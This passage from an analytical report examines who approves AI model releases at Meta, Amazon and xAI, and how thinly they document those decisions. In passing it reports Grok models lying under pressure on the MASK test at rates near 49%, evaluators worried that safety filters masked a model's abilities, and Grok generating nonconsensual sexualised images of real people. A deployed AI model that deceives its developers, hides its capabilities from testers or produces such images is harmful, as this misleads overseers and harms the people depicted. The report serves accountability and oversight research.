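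Meta's past openness is a poor guide here because Llama 4 Maverick, one of its earlier open models, scored 26.1% on the virology test, about half of Muse Spark's score. Meta has said that the framework applies to both open and closed models, so the officers should have concluded that Muse Spark Open carried moderate risk or less even without monitoring.

Meta could have had good grounds for its decision. It might have removed dangerous material from the training data, or found that retraining the model did not restore much dangerous ability. A weaker argument would be that attackers can already download something as good, and Meta's claim to have the best *US* open model suggests that they can get it from abroad. That might have been enough under the old "uniquely enable" test, but a model can "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe even if other models could too.

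The April promise of a separate report for any "substantially different" release should apply to this one. The most important results in that report would be those from a version retrained to comply. The officers could turn on max reasoning once they were satisfied and turn it off again later, but they cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

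## Amazon's senior leadership review

Amazon's senior leaders have to approve a frontier model only if the company's testers report that it has crossed a danger threshold. Amazon has published evaluations of two models under its framework, Nova Premier in 2025 and Nova 2 Lite in 2026. The testers found that neither had crossed a threshold, so Amazon may never have used its approval procedure.

Amazon published the Frontier Model Safety Framework for the Paris summit in February 2025. It sets a single threshold for each of three dangers, without the graded ratings that Microsoft and Meta use:

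- *Weapons.* The model can give expert-level instruction that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- *Hacking.* The model would let somebody with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of the subject discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.
- *Automated AI research.* The model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks.

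For weapons and hacking, the help counts only if it goes materially beyond what people can get from public research and existing tools, such as internet search.

### The report to three officers

Section 4 of the framework covers governance. Before a release, testers run a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the most the model can do. If the result exceeds a threshold, the testing team must report it to "Amazon senior leadership", directing the report to the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership reviews the plan for safeguards, including how Amazon will measure whether they work, and approves the safeguards before deployment. Staff then test the model with the safeguards in place, and senior leadership reviews the results "as part of a go/no-go decision".

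Amazon does not define "senior leadership". The most natural reading is the three recipients of the report, since Amazon names them in the sentence after the one that requires it. But the term could also mean a wider group that includes the chief executive, Andy Jassy, and on whose behalf the three officers receive the report. If only the three officers decide, two of them work outside the model organisation. People outside Amazon cannot tell who decides if the group is wider.

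Amazon also does not state who makes the final go/no-go decision. Senior leaders "approve" the safeguards, but they only "review" the later test results as part of that decision. Amazon probably means that they make the decision too. The omission matters because the decision about residual risk comes at the end, when staff know how well the safeguards worked, and judging whether safeguards are good enough is harder than approving a plan for them.

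Amazon has not published a rule for resolving disagreements among the three officers. For example, the framework does not specify whether the chief security officer's objection would block a release if the head of the model organisation did not object. Section 4 gives the board of directors no role.

On paper, the leaders' authority also covers only deployment. Amazon promises not to deploy a model whose risks it cannot adequately reduce, but it does not promise to stop training the model or using it internally. This limit is reasonable for weapons, where the main danger comes from outside users, but it works poorly for automated AI research, because a model that can replace Amazon's researchers could do so inside Amazon long before anyone proposes to sell it.

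### Models below the thresholds

If testers find that a model has not crossed a threshold, their results "will be reviewed during launch processes". Amazon does not describe these processes or identify the reviewers, and nobody in senior leadership has to look at the results, even if the model came close to the threshold.

The testers' finding therefore determines both whether the model needs special safeguards and whether anyone senior has to know about it. Testers who are unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold have no intermediate rating to give it. Meta's officers could rate Muse Spark high-risk based on doubt, because that rating only required safeguards. At Amazon, the same doubt would have to lead to either a report to three executives or no report.

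Section 4 doesn't tell testers to escalate doubtful results, though a sensible tester would mention a close result to a manager. Amazon does tell its employees "when in doubt, escalate" as part of its general security culture, but that advice appears in an appendix on protecting Amazon's systems. Amazon requires safeguards on every frontier model it releases publicly, whatever the test results, but it sets no standard for those safeguards on models below the thresholds.

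### The holders of the three posts

When Amazon published the framework, Rohit Prasad was the senior vice president in charge of its artificial general intelligence (AGI) organisation, which built the Nova models. In December 2025 the company put model development, custom chips and quantum computing under another senior vice president, Peter DeSantis. It named Pieter Abbeel to lead the Frontier Model Research team, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). Prasad left the company, so DeSantis is almost certainly the first recipient now. Abbeel runs the team that builds the most advanced models but has no role in section 4.

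DeSantis probably reports to Jassy, though press reports differ on his position. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) described him as leading the AGI unit of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) gave him a title from the AWS computing division he used to run. If he is still within AWS, his manager would be its chief executive, Matt Garman, whose business sells the models.

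DeSantis is a product leader. On 1 December 2026 he introduced Ergo, Amazon's newest model, at the company's annual cloud conference. He said it was close to the best closed models and cost a fraction of the price of similar ones. DeSantis also runs Amazon's chip business, and Ergo helps to sell the chips. Gillin reported that Ergo generates text about five and a half times faster on a new system that combines two Amazon processors.

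His division also now depends on fewer models. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Amazon was retiring most of the Nova range to concentrate on one new frontier model. eWeek reported that the change followed job cuts in the AGI organisation, including in post-training, the stage when developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. If testers had reported that the new model crossed a threshold, DeSantis would have had no comparable model of his own to launch instead.

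The chief security officer is better placed to object. Steve Schmidt, who had previously run security at AWS, held that post when Amazon published the framework. His job covered the whole company, so the head of the model organisation did not set his pay or budget. His expertise fits the hacking threshold well, but the biological one less so. He is easy to confuse with Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of AWS, who has written publicly about the safety of models that AWS sells but has no role under Section 4.

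Amazon's description of the third recipient is the vaguest. "Legal counsel" could mean the company's top lawyer, David Zapolsky in 2025, or a lawyer assigned to the model team. Zapolsky was a senior vice president and could speak to DeSantis as an equal, whereas a product lawyer probably could not. Lawyers also usually advise and leave the decision to someone else. Sending the report to a lawyer could also help Amazon argue in a later lawsuit that the report is a confidential legal communication.

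### The Responsible AI Governance Program

In section 4, Amazon promised to make the framework part of its company-wide Responsible AI Governance Program. Amazon says this will provide "Amazon-wide visibility" into what the framework requires and whether teams follow it. That visibility is useful for oversight, but it does not give anyone the power to stop a release.

A fuller description comes from Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), its answers to a questionnaire on how AI developers manage risk. Amazon wrote that a central "dedicated Responsible AI Governance team" works with other responsible AI teams to keep policies consistent and up to date and to promote compliance. The other teams write requirements for the staff who build AI products and assess how well they meet them.

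Amazon did not name the head of the central team, give that person's job title or manager, or claim that the team approves releases. It describes a team that writes and monitors rules, much as Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI does, though Microsoft has at least given a name for that office. Amazon's team covers all of the company's AI and a wide range of concerns, including fairness, privacy and transparency, so severe risks from frontier models are only one part of its work.

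An outside body of this kind might be the natural choice to check a doubtful result from the testers. Amazon could, for example, require the testers to send that body every evaluation of a frontier model, whether or not the model crossed a threshold. The company may already do this privately.

### What the testers found

Most of what the public knows about how Amazon applies its framework comes from the two Nova evaluations. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) combined standard benchmarks with tests by human experts. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with a much larger study of weapons risks. Both teams sent evidence to two outside reviewers. Nemesys Insights assessed weapons risks, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI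 models, assessed automated AI research.

| | Nova Premier (2025) | Nova 2 Lite (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 84% | 82% |
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry | 66% | 71% |
| Correcting errors in laboratory procedures | 48% | 49% |
| Virology troubleshooting (expert average: 22.1%) | 30% | 29% |
| Outside study of weapons risks | 120 prompts, with three experts scoring each answer | Nearly 800 participants |
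| Nemesys's finding | An ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons | Below the weapons threshold, with a meaningful gain in planning radiological attacks |
| METR's finding on AI research | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| Amazon's conclusion | Safe for public release | Safe for public release |
| Approver named | None | None |

The Nemesys study of Nova Premier produced the most worrying of these results. Experts had marked some of its 120 prompts as ones a model should definitely not answer. Nova Premier answered 44 of those directly, a failure rate of 61%. Krishna and colleagues report that its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys called its analysis limited and exploratory, and accurate answers about microbiology do not amount to a finished weapon. But Amazon had no rule requiring a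 senior executive to review the 61% failure rate before release.

#### Testing with the safeguards on

Nova Premier's hacking results have a more basic problem. The framework requires testers to measure the model's abilities before testing its safeguards, but in one of the hacking puzzles, content filters cut the model off mid-attack. Krishna and colleagues also suggest that the model left some cryptographic attacks unfinished because of its safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If they are right, the test did not measure the model's full abilities.

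Amazon's internal security teams then tried to use Nova Premier to write malware and find unknown vulnerabilities. They concluded that it met the safety requirements, citing its refusals and content filters. Those safeguards are a good reason to think the finished product was fairly safe, but they show little about whether the model was below a capability threshold, which concerns what it can do without safeguards.

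METR raised a similar concern about the automated research tests. Its reviewers noted that filters had been running during simulations of high-stakes research and recommended repeating some of the tests without them to make sure the model wasn't hiding its abilities.

Whether testers turn off a model's safeguards affects who signs off on it. A model that can do something dangerous but usually refuses should go to the three officers, who would then judge whether the refusals were reliable. If the testers leave the safeguards on and see few dangerous answers, they may record the model as below the threshold, and the officers would never receive a report. Nova Premier's weak scores on the harder puzzles suggest that it would have stayed below the threshold with the safeguards off too, but a stronger model might not.

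For Nova 2 Lite, Amazon gave METR extra information to help rule out "severe under-elicitation", a serious failure to draw out what the model can do. METR wrote that this increased its confidence in the results. It based its conclusion mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied, so it checked Amazon's tests rather than running its own. Amazon also told METR about the delay between the model's internal use and its release, which suggests that someone at the company recognised that internal use matters.

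On 40 standard hacking puzzles, Nova 2 Lite improved by a modest 7.5% on earlier models, mostly on easy puzzles, and it often needed step-by-step guidance. In realistic practice networks, it gave testers only a marginal advantage in cloud security. Krishna and colleagues take this to mean that the model's abilities "naturally align with legitimate security education", but a simpler explanation is that it was not yet good at hacking.

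They also describe the hacking threshold in two ways. One passage refers to help for a "non-expert", and another to help for "moderately skilled actors", which matches the framework. Turning a novice into a hacker takes a more capable model than improving someone with some training, so testers who applied the first version would be using a looser limit than Amazon had published. Nova 2 Lite was probably below both thresholds.

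#### The radiological finding

The study of nearly 800 people produced the clearest example of a decision that fell outside section 4. Nemesys found that Nova 2 Lite made people meaningfully better at the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack, which spreads radioactive material, but judged the model below the overall threshold for weapons.

Both findings can be true, because a better plan does not mean that a non-expert can reliably build and use a weapon. But the published threshold covers "a CBRN weapon", which includes radiological weapons on their own, so a strong enough result in that one area would cross it. Somebody had to decide how strong the result needed to be, and Amazon has published no number for it.

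Amazon responded by improving its safety filters and adding monitoring for relevant topics. This good response shows that testers' results can lead to changes even below the threshold. On paper, though, senior leadership approves safeguards only after a report that a model has exceeded a threshold. The radiological safeguards therefore did not need the three officers' approval, and Krishna and colleagues do not say who decided they were adequate or whether anyone retested the model with them in place.

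### The people who wrote the evaluations

Both evaluations list their authors' affiliation as Amazon Nova Responsible AI, which is named after the product they tested. One of those authors, Abhinav Mohanty, also co-wrote *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Langford, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the first Nova models, which was published under the name Amazon AGI. The testers therefore probably worked in the organisation that built the models. DeSantis has run that organisation since December 2025.

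Like Meta's safety staff, testers in that position can see a model early. But if it crossed a threshold, they would have to report it to the executive at the top of their own reporting line. The chief security officer and legal counsel would get the same report, which should make it hard for the model organisation to suppress. The arrangement offers less protection before a report is written, when managers may want testers to read an ambiguous result as a pass.

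Both evaluations conclude that the model is "safe for public release". Neither names an approver or mentions a review by senior leadership. Amazon also overstates the external reviewers' role when it writes that they agreed Nova 2 Lite was safe to release. METR's statement concerned only the automated research threshold, and the Nemesys finding, as Amazon reports it, concerned only weapons. No outside reviewer assessed the hacking risk or recommended the launch.

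The reports also came out after the models. Amazon had been selling Nova Premier since the end of April 2025, but the model's evaluation report cites a web page consulted on 23 June and appeared in July. Nova 2 Lite was released on 2 December 2025, according to its AWS service card, and its evaluation report followed in January 2026. Amazon's promise to publish evaluation information "in connection with" a launch is loose enough to allow a delay. Testers may well have finished their work before each release.

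Amazon's second generation of Nova had four models, according to its technical report, but the company appears to have published a framework evaluation only of Lite. Krishna and colleagues promised reports on others as Amazon made them generally available. Nova 2 Omni was in preview for selected customers from December 2025, eWeek reported, and by July 2026 Amazon had reduced its development to maintenance. A model can therefore reach paying customers and be wound down without a public evaluation.

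### Whether the 2025 framework is still current

Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year and update it "as necessary". It doesn't appear to have published a later version, and the January 2026 evaluation cites the 2025 text. Amazon may have kept its promise by reviewing the text in early 2026 and finding nothing to change, but it has not announced such a review.

The text is somewhat out of date. It does not cover loss of control or harmful manipulation, which Microsoft added to its own framework in 2026. Amazon also signed the EU's entire Code of Practice, which envisages an executive who monitors systemic risk, but the text names no one for that role. DeSantis could not hold it, because he runs research and products. The chief security officer might be able to, and Amazon may have given the EU's AI Office a fuller document that assigns the role.

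California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (Acheson and Epstein, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law firm ZwillGen (2025) says companies must update their published framework every year, though the statute allows a company to review its framework and leave it unchanged. It is unclear whether Amazon has to comply, because the duty applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Amazon declined to disclose the computing power behind Nova Premier in Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI companies on openness.

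Gillin reported that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion at a time. By the rule of thumb that puts Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 somewhat below the EU's threshold, Amazon would have needed about 30 trillion tokens of training data to reach the EU's threshold and about 300 trillion, roughly nine times what Microsoft used, to reach California's. Ergo is therefore more likely to fall under the European rules than the Californian ones, unless Amazon used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, which this rough estimate leaves out.

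### An open model under a framework for closed ones

Ergo is also the hardest case for section 4, because Amazon released its weights. Gillin reported that the licence lets anyone fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, subject to an acceptable use policy. As with Muse Spark Open, releasing the weights makes most of the safeguards in the company's framework ineffective, including content filters and weight security. The main safeguard on Amazon's list that would still apply is training the model to resist malicious fine-tuning.

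A model that had crossed a threshold would therefore be almost impossible to release this way under Amazon's own rules. If Amazon followed them, its testers presumably found Ergo below all three thresholds. Section 4 then did not require a senior leadership review, and the release that is hardest for Amazon to reverse needed only the ordinary launch process. DeSantis must have known about the launch, since he presented it, but that does not mean he had to examine the safety results and approve them.

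The hacking threshold is especially important for Ergo because Ergo writes software so well. Amazon (2026), the Frontier Model Research team's launch announcement, reports that Ergo completes 65.4% of a set of private software engineering tasks, compared with 55.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 40.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Ergo also scores more than twice as high as Muse Spark Open. Good software engineers are not always good hackers, so these figures do not show that Ergo is above the threshold. But the Nova models were much weaker programmers, so their results are a poor guide to Ergo's abilities.

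### Models that Amazon sells but did not build

The framework applies only to "frontier models developed by Amazon". Amazon also sells other companies' models through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI, including more than a hundred open-weight models and Anthropic's Claude. The testers, the three officers and senior leadership have no duties under section 4 when Amazon adds one of these models to its catalogue, even one far more capable than anything Amazon has built.

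In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials about Anthropic's two newest models, according to *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report in Arab News. Anthropic had just released one of them, Claude Fable 5, a public version of a model it had held back because of its hacking ability. That same week, within days of the release, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from both models, citing a way around the safeguard against finding security holes. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide.

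The report relies on one unnamed source, although The Information had reported Jassy's concerns earlier. Amazon did not confirm the conversation, and a spokesperson said governments often seek the company's advice on security risks. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed only "minor" flaws that other public models could also find.

If the account is right, Jassy was willing to raise a safety problem that could cost his company sales. Amazon sells Claude and is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had a lot to lose from a shutdown. But it was also building a rival model, which a restriction on Anthropic could have helped. Jassy took his concerns to the government but had no formal say over the outcome. Under the framework, he would have a formal say over an Amazon model only if "senior leadership" includes him.

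Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock with stronger safeguards. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Herzog wrote that the company's AI red team had worked with Anthropic to improve the safeguards, and that the result gave attackers no significant new abilities. She does not say that she approved the model's return, but her post gives a named executive's public judgement of a model's safety, which neither Nova evaluation does.

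## xAI's unnamed risk owners

Amazon at least lists the job titles of the three people who receive a report about a dangerous model. xAI has published four versions of its framework since February 2025 without stating who approves releases of Grok, its family of models. It assigns individual dangers to employees it calls "risk owners", but has never published their names, job titles or number. Company filings and press reports suggest that Elon Musk decides on releases. Musk founded xAI in 2023, ran it as chief executive and now controls SpaceX, the rocket company that bought it in February 2026.

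### Four versions in sixteen months

The first version was a draft, and an early copy is dated 10 February 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit (xAI, 2025). xAI reissued it ten days later (xAI, 2025). The company meant the draft to apply only to models "not currently in development" and promised an update within three months, but took six. In the meantime it released Grok 4, which the draft did not cover because training had begun in about September 2024.

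xAI (2025) published its finished Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025. On 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect in California, xAI (2025) renamed it the Frontier AI Framework and added a statement that it complied with the law. xAI seems to have pasted in the old text hastily, because a footnote and a page number from the August version appear in the middle of a sentence about laboratory protocols. The current version, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026 and follows the EU's Code of Practice closely.

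| | Draft, February 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Risk owners | One each planned for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control | Reduce the risks assigned to them | The same, plus periodic audits and watching for incidents | Reduce risks and watch for incidents; no audits |
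| Rule for release | Safeguards adequate only if test scores stay within thresholds | Balance "various factors" | Balance "various factors", after a review of test results | Only if risks "are determined to be acceptable" |
| Benefits may outweigh a risk found in testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passage deleted |
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions answered | No figure | Fewer than 1 in 20 | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No figure |
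| Dishonesty rate on the MASK test | Example only: under 50% | Below 1 in 2 | Below 1 in 2 | No figure |
| Staff reports of breaches | Anonymous, with protection from retaliation | The same | The same | "Employee escalation" |

xAI has never had its strictest rule and real thresholds in force together. Under the draft, Grok's safeguards would count as adequate "only if" its scores stayed within stated thresholds. But xAI wrote those thresholds as the placeholder "X%", with an example beside it. When it supplied two real figures in August, it replaced the rule with a promise to balance various factors.

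xAI also softened its emergency plans. In February it said it would "immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent catastrophe and shut down a system that was making one materially more likely. By August it said only that it "may" take these steps.

The June 2026 text is stricter in two respects. xAI no longer reserves the right to release a model when its expected benefits outweigh a risk that testers have found. It also promises not to release a model, or continue developing or using it, unless the risks are acceptable. Amazon's equivalent promise covers only deployment.

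The phrase "are determined to be acceptable" comes from the Code, whose drafters had reason to leave open who decides because they were writing for many companies. xAI was writing only about itself, so that reason did not apply. The company also refers to a "final decision" that reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", without saying whose judgement it is.

### The two numbers that disappeared

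For ten months, outsiders could check Grok against two published release criteria. The first, on dangerous knowledge, used a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry that xAI wrote with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. xAI said it would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions.

On paper, xAI's limit was stricter than Meta's example standard of 80% safe answers. But Meta also gives a figure for requests that use typical tricks to get around safeguards, and xAI did not state whether its limit had to hold for such requests. The questions were also private, so outsiders could not check the result.

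The other criterion used MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50%. Its November 2025 model card for Grok 4.1 reported a rate of 49% in reasoning mode, up from 43% for Grok 4. Meta's Muse Spark models were honest under pressure at least 82.5% of the time, although the two companies may have scored their tests differently.

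*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning a model that pursues its own aims with disastrous results. This is a little harsh, because a model is harder to control if its developer cannot trust its reports. But a limit of one lie in two does not establish that trust. The LessWrong version added that xAI had not stated whether its model met the 1 in 20 limit. The newsletter reported that xAI had not replied.

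The June 2026 framework omits both numbers. xAI now refers to "risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of safety, and to risk tiers for each danger, but it publishes neither the criteria nor the tiers. It no longer lists the tests it uses. Microsoft also avoids numbers, but it publishes descriptions of its risk levels.

xAI has not explained why it dropped the number. There are good reasons to do so, since public tests go out of date and developers can train a model to do well on them, even by accident. xAI may also have given the AI Office in Brussels a fuller version. But the reasons could also be self-interested. New York's attorney general would find a limit of 1 in 20 much easier to enforce than an unpublished tier, and Grok 4.1's MASK score left almost no room under that limit for a slightly less honest successor.

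xAI never set a number for hacking. In 2025 it relied on training Grok to refuse, because outside testers had found its models less capable at realistic attacks than a human professional. By June 2026 it was warning that leading models connected to tools could already give attackers "meaningful uplift", including in developing exploits. xAI's published view of the danger therefore grew more serious during the same six months in which it withdrew its published limits.

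### What a risk owner does

A risk owner's job is to reduce a particular risk. xAI has never given risk owners a say over whether to release a model. The February draft was the most specific about them, with one planned for each of three dangers. Since August, xAI has said only indirectly that it has designated some: "we integrate the approach of designating risk owners".

In December xAI also made the risk owners responsible for "periodic audits to enforce framework implementation". The employee who chose the safeguards against biological misuse might therefore also have audited them, which a bank would not allow.

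In June xAI removed the audits, and it now mentions risk owners only in its section on incident reporting. These owners look for problems through internal tests, automated alerts, complaints and public comments on X, Musk's social network.

The governance section is two sentences long. In the first, xAI says it has internal structures "designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws". In the second, it refers to "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether its risk functions follow the framework. The reviews could improve on the audits, since lawyers who did not build the safeguards may be quicker to criticise them. But xAI does not say who leads the reviews, how often they happen or who receives the findings. It also does not identify the separate monitoring executive envisaged in the Code.

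The June text also no longer promises employees that they can report breaches anonymously and be protected from retaliation, as earlier versions did. It lists "employee escalation" as one of several ways to learn of an incident, and mentions anonymous reporting channels only as something that monitoring after a release may include. California law still protects many employees who raise safety concerns.

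In 2025, after the US Defense Department gave xAI a contract, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to ask who would be held accountable for any programme failures related to Grok, according to The Verge Today. A publicly named risk owner at xAI would have been part of an answer. Her letter followed a series of antisemitic posts that Grok had published on X that summer.

### Musk before and after the SpaceX takeover

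According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public in June 2026, Musk was chief executive and a director of xAI from March 2023, and also became its president and treasurer when it merged with X in March 2025. xAI is now a subsidiary of SpaceX, where Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, so Grok's developers still ultimately report to him.

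SpaceX lists only three executive officers: Musk; Gwynne Shotwell, who runs operations; and Bret Johnsen, who runs finance. AI is one of SpaceX's three business segments, and the head of a segment would normally count as an executive officer, yet nobody on the list has the specific job of running AI. The most likely explanation is that Musk runs it himself. Somebody in Palo Alto, where Grok's engineers work, may also approve ordinary releases without being senior enough for the list.

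The takeover gave xAI's leaders a larger board to answer to. SpaceX expected to have eight directors and judged five of them independent under stock exchange rules. The prospectus provides for an audit committee and a committee for pay and nominations, but none for safety or AI. The board oversees risk, while management is "principally tasked" with assessing and controlling it.

The directors have little power over Musk. One class of shares elects just over half of the board, and only its holders can remove Musk as a director or from his leadership posts. SpaceX expected Musk to hold enough votes to make it a "controlled company", which may opt out of some of the exchange's independence rules. Musk has also been primarily responsible for setting the other executive officers' pay, although the board approved their shares. Nobody could punish Musk for refusing to release a model or easily stop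 him from releasing one.

Grok is under strong commercial pressure. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described an AI business with billions of dollars of debt, scant revenue and well-funded rivals. SpaceX has since told investors that cheaper computing will bring in more users, whose data will improve the models and attract more users. Delaying a Grok release would interrupt that cycle.

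SpaceX's prospectus also describes a method it calls "the Algorithm", in which engineers question requirements, delete unnecessary steps and only then speed up what remains. SpaceX says it applies the method across the organisation and learns more from early failures than from "protracted analysis". The method has worked very well for rockets without people on board. A safety review before a model's release is slow and often finds nothing, so an engineer who follows the method might well want to delete it.

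#### "Everyone's job"

In February 2026, after former employees complained to reporters about the state of safety work at xAI, Musk defended the absence of a strong safety department, replying on X that safety was everyone's job at his companies. He dismissed separate departments as a way to reassure outsiders and pointed to the records of Tesla's cars and SpaceX's rockets.

A safety team without power can make a company look cautious while others make the decisions, and engineers who feel responsible for their own work catch mistakes early. But SpaceX doesn't rely only on its engineers' sense of responsibility to keep its rockets safe. According to its prospectus, the Federal Aviation Administration generally licenses launches one at a time, and after several failed tests of its Starship rocket, SpaceX could not fly again until the agency was satisfied. Grok has no equivalent regulator.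 xAI wrote in 2025 that managing the risks of AI presents "unique challenges" compared with fields such as aerospace engineering.

Making safety "everyone's job" also doesn't settle who decides when engineers disagree. In practice Musk presumably does, so each decision depends on how careful he is at the time.

#### Models built with Cursor

A new partnership may complicate the matter. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply computing power to Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, and to work with it on improving Grok and possibly developing new models. The two companies would jointly own any model they developed, and either could distribute or sell it. SpaceX also got an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares.

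When SpaceX described the agreement, it did not mention a safety review before either company releases a joint model. On a plain reading, Cursor could release one that xAI's risk owners considered too dangerous, unless the contract has a restriction that SpaceX did not describe. If SpaceX bought Cursor, the problem would mostly disappear, since both companies would answer to Musk.

### The people who worked on safety

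Musk runs several companies and cannot read every test result, so a lot depends on the staff below him. The fullest account of their position is a lawsuit that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, filed in California in June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, summarises the complaint. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and was in a leadership position within months. He says he repeatedly warned that neglecting safety would almost certainly lead the company to break the law, for example by spreading discrimination or helping people make weapons of mass destruction.

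Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing, but that his own supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reading of the complaint, adds that Kim had worked on re-evaluating Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies after Grok compared itself to Hitler in July 2025. If so, xAI lost someone working on one of its most public failures, only weeks after promising in its August framework to protect staff who reported breaches.

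These are allegations by one side in a lawsuit. Kim filed days before SpaceX's share sale, when the company would have had the most reason to settle, and he now leads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose work gives him a public reason to stress the issue. Blaming Ba also helps his case, because he can present himself as the employee who was following the chief executive's wishes. Still, the account is plausible, and if it is true, Musk might have approved a release based on tests that his deputy had weakened without telling him.

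More safety staff left soon afterwards. CNN reported in January 2026 that three had announced their departures: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. They did not give reasons. Ba left in February.

Most of xAI's other co-founders left between February and late March, according to a letter from SOC Investment Group described in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The shareholder group, which owned no SpaceX shares, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX had omitted from its prospectus both the departures and a post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SpaceX had warned investors in general terms about personnel changes.

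The turnover makes it harder for outsiders to identify the risk owners. Any list xAI might have drawn up for the December framework was probably out of date by spring, and the company has not announced who now leads its safety work.

xAI has also had outside help. Its 2025 frameworks credit SecureBio, the US standards agency NIST, the research organisation RAND and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium with helping to identify the steps in making a weapon at which Grok should refuse to assist. When it launched in 2023, xAI listed Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. Hendrycks is a co-author of MASK and of another test on xAI's 2025 list. None of these advisers had a stated power to block a release, and xAI dropped the passage crediting the four organisations from the June 2026 text.

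### The image-editing scandal

In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit posted pictures with Grok, including pictures of other people. Users were soon asking it to undress women and, in some cases, children. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that assesses products for families, reported that people were already widely using Grok to make such fakes in summer 2025. It also found that Grok produced harmful material even in the mode meant for children, and that teenagers could easily reach its adult features.

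Grok's loose limits were partly a design choice. Its image generator, Imagine, has a "Spicy" mode, and its voice assistant has an "Unhinged" one. SpaceX says in its prospectus that such modes are meant to give users "greater flexibility and control", but acknowledges that they bring heightened risks, including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". SpaceX disclosed this months after the scandal, so the disclosure does not show what anyone at xAI had considered before adding the edit button.

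#### Who set the limits

The available reporting points to Musk as xAI's risk owner. In January 2026 CNN, citing unnamed sources, reported that he had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok and had complained at a recent staff meeting about the limits on Imagine. His own posts partly support this. As criticism grew, he explained on X what kinds of nudity Grok was supposed to allow, which suggests he knew the rule and had the authority to announce it.

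This does not prove that he approved the edit button. No public document records who did, or whether anyone objected. An engineer might have launched it as a routine feature without being told to, because Musk's views on censorship were well known in the company.

#### How the company responded

xAI's defence was that users had broken the rules. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and that he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. He also said Grok was designed to follow local law and refuse illegal requests, and that the company fixed any failure as soon as it found one.

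On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation and editing on the network to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool and made the remaining users easier to trace. Five days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers.

xAI had some warning of how this kind of failure would unfold. In its December framework, dated within days of the edit button's launch, it described Grok's presence on X as a safety measure, because staff could watch what the public did with it and respond rapidly. Here the complaints were public from the start, and it still took about two weeks to introduce a rule that a cautious reviewer could have required before launch.

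The scandal is better evidence about the habits of the people who approve xAI's releases than about the framework. The same leaders would presumably decide whether a model that could provide dangerous information about viruses was ready for release. xAI wrote the framework for catastrophes such as biological attacks, and nothing in it required a review of whether an image editor would produce humiliating images of people. The June version still has no category for sexual images.

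#### What regulators asked

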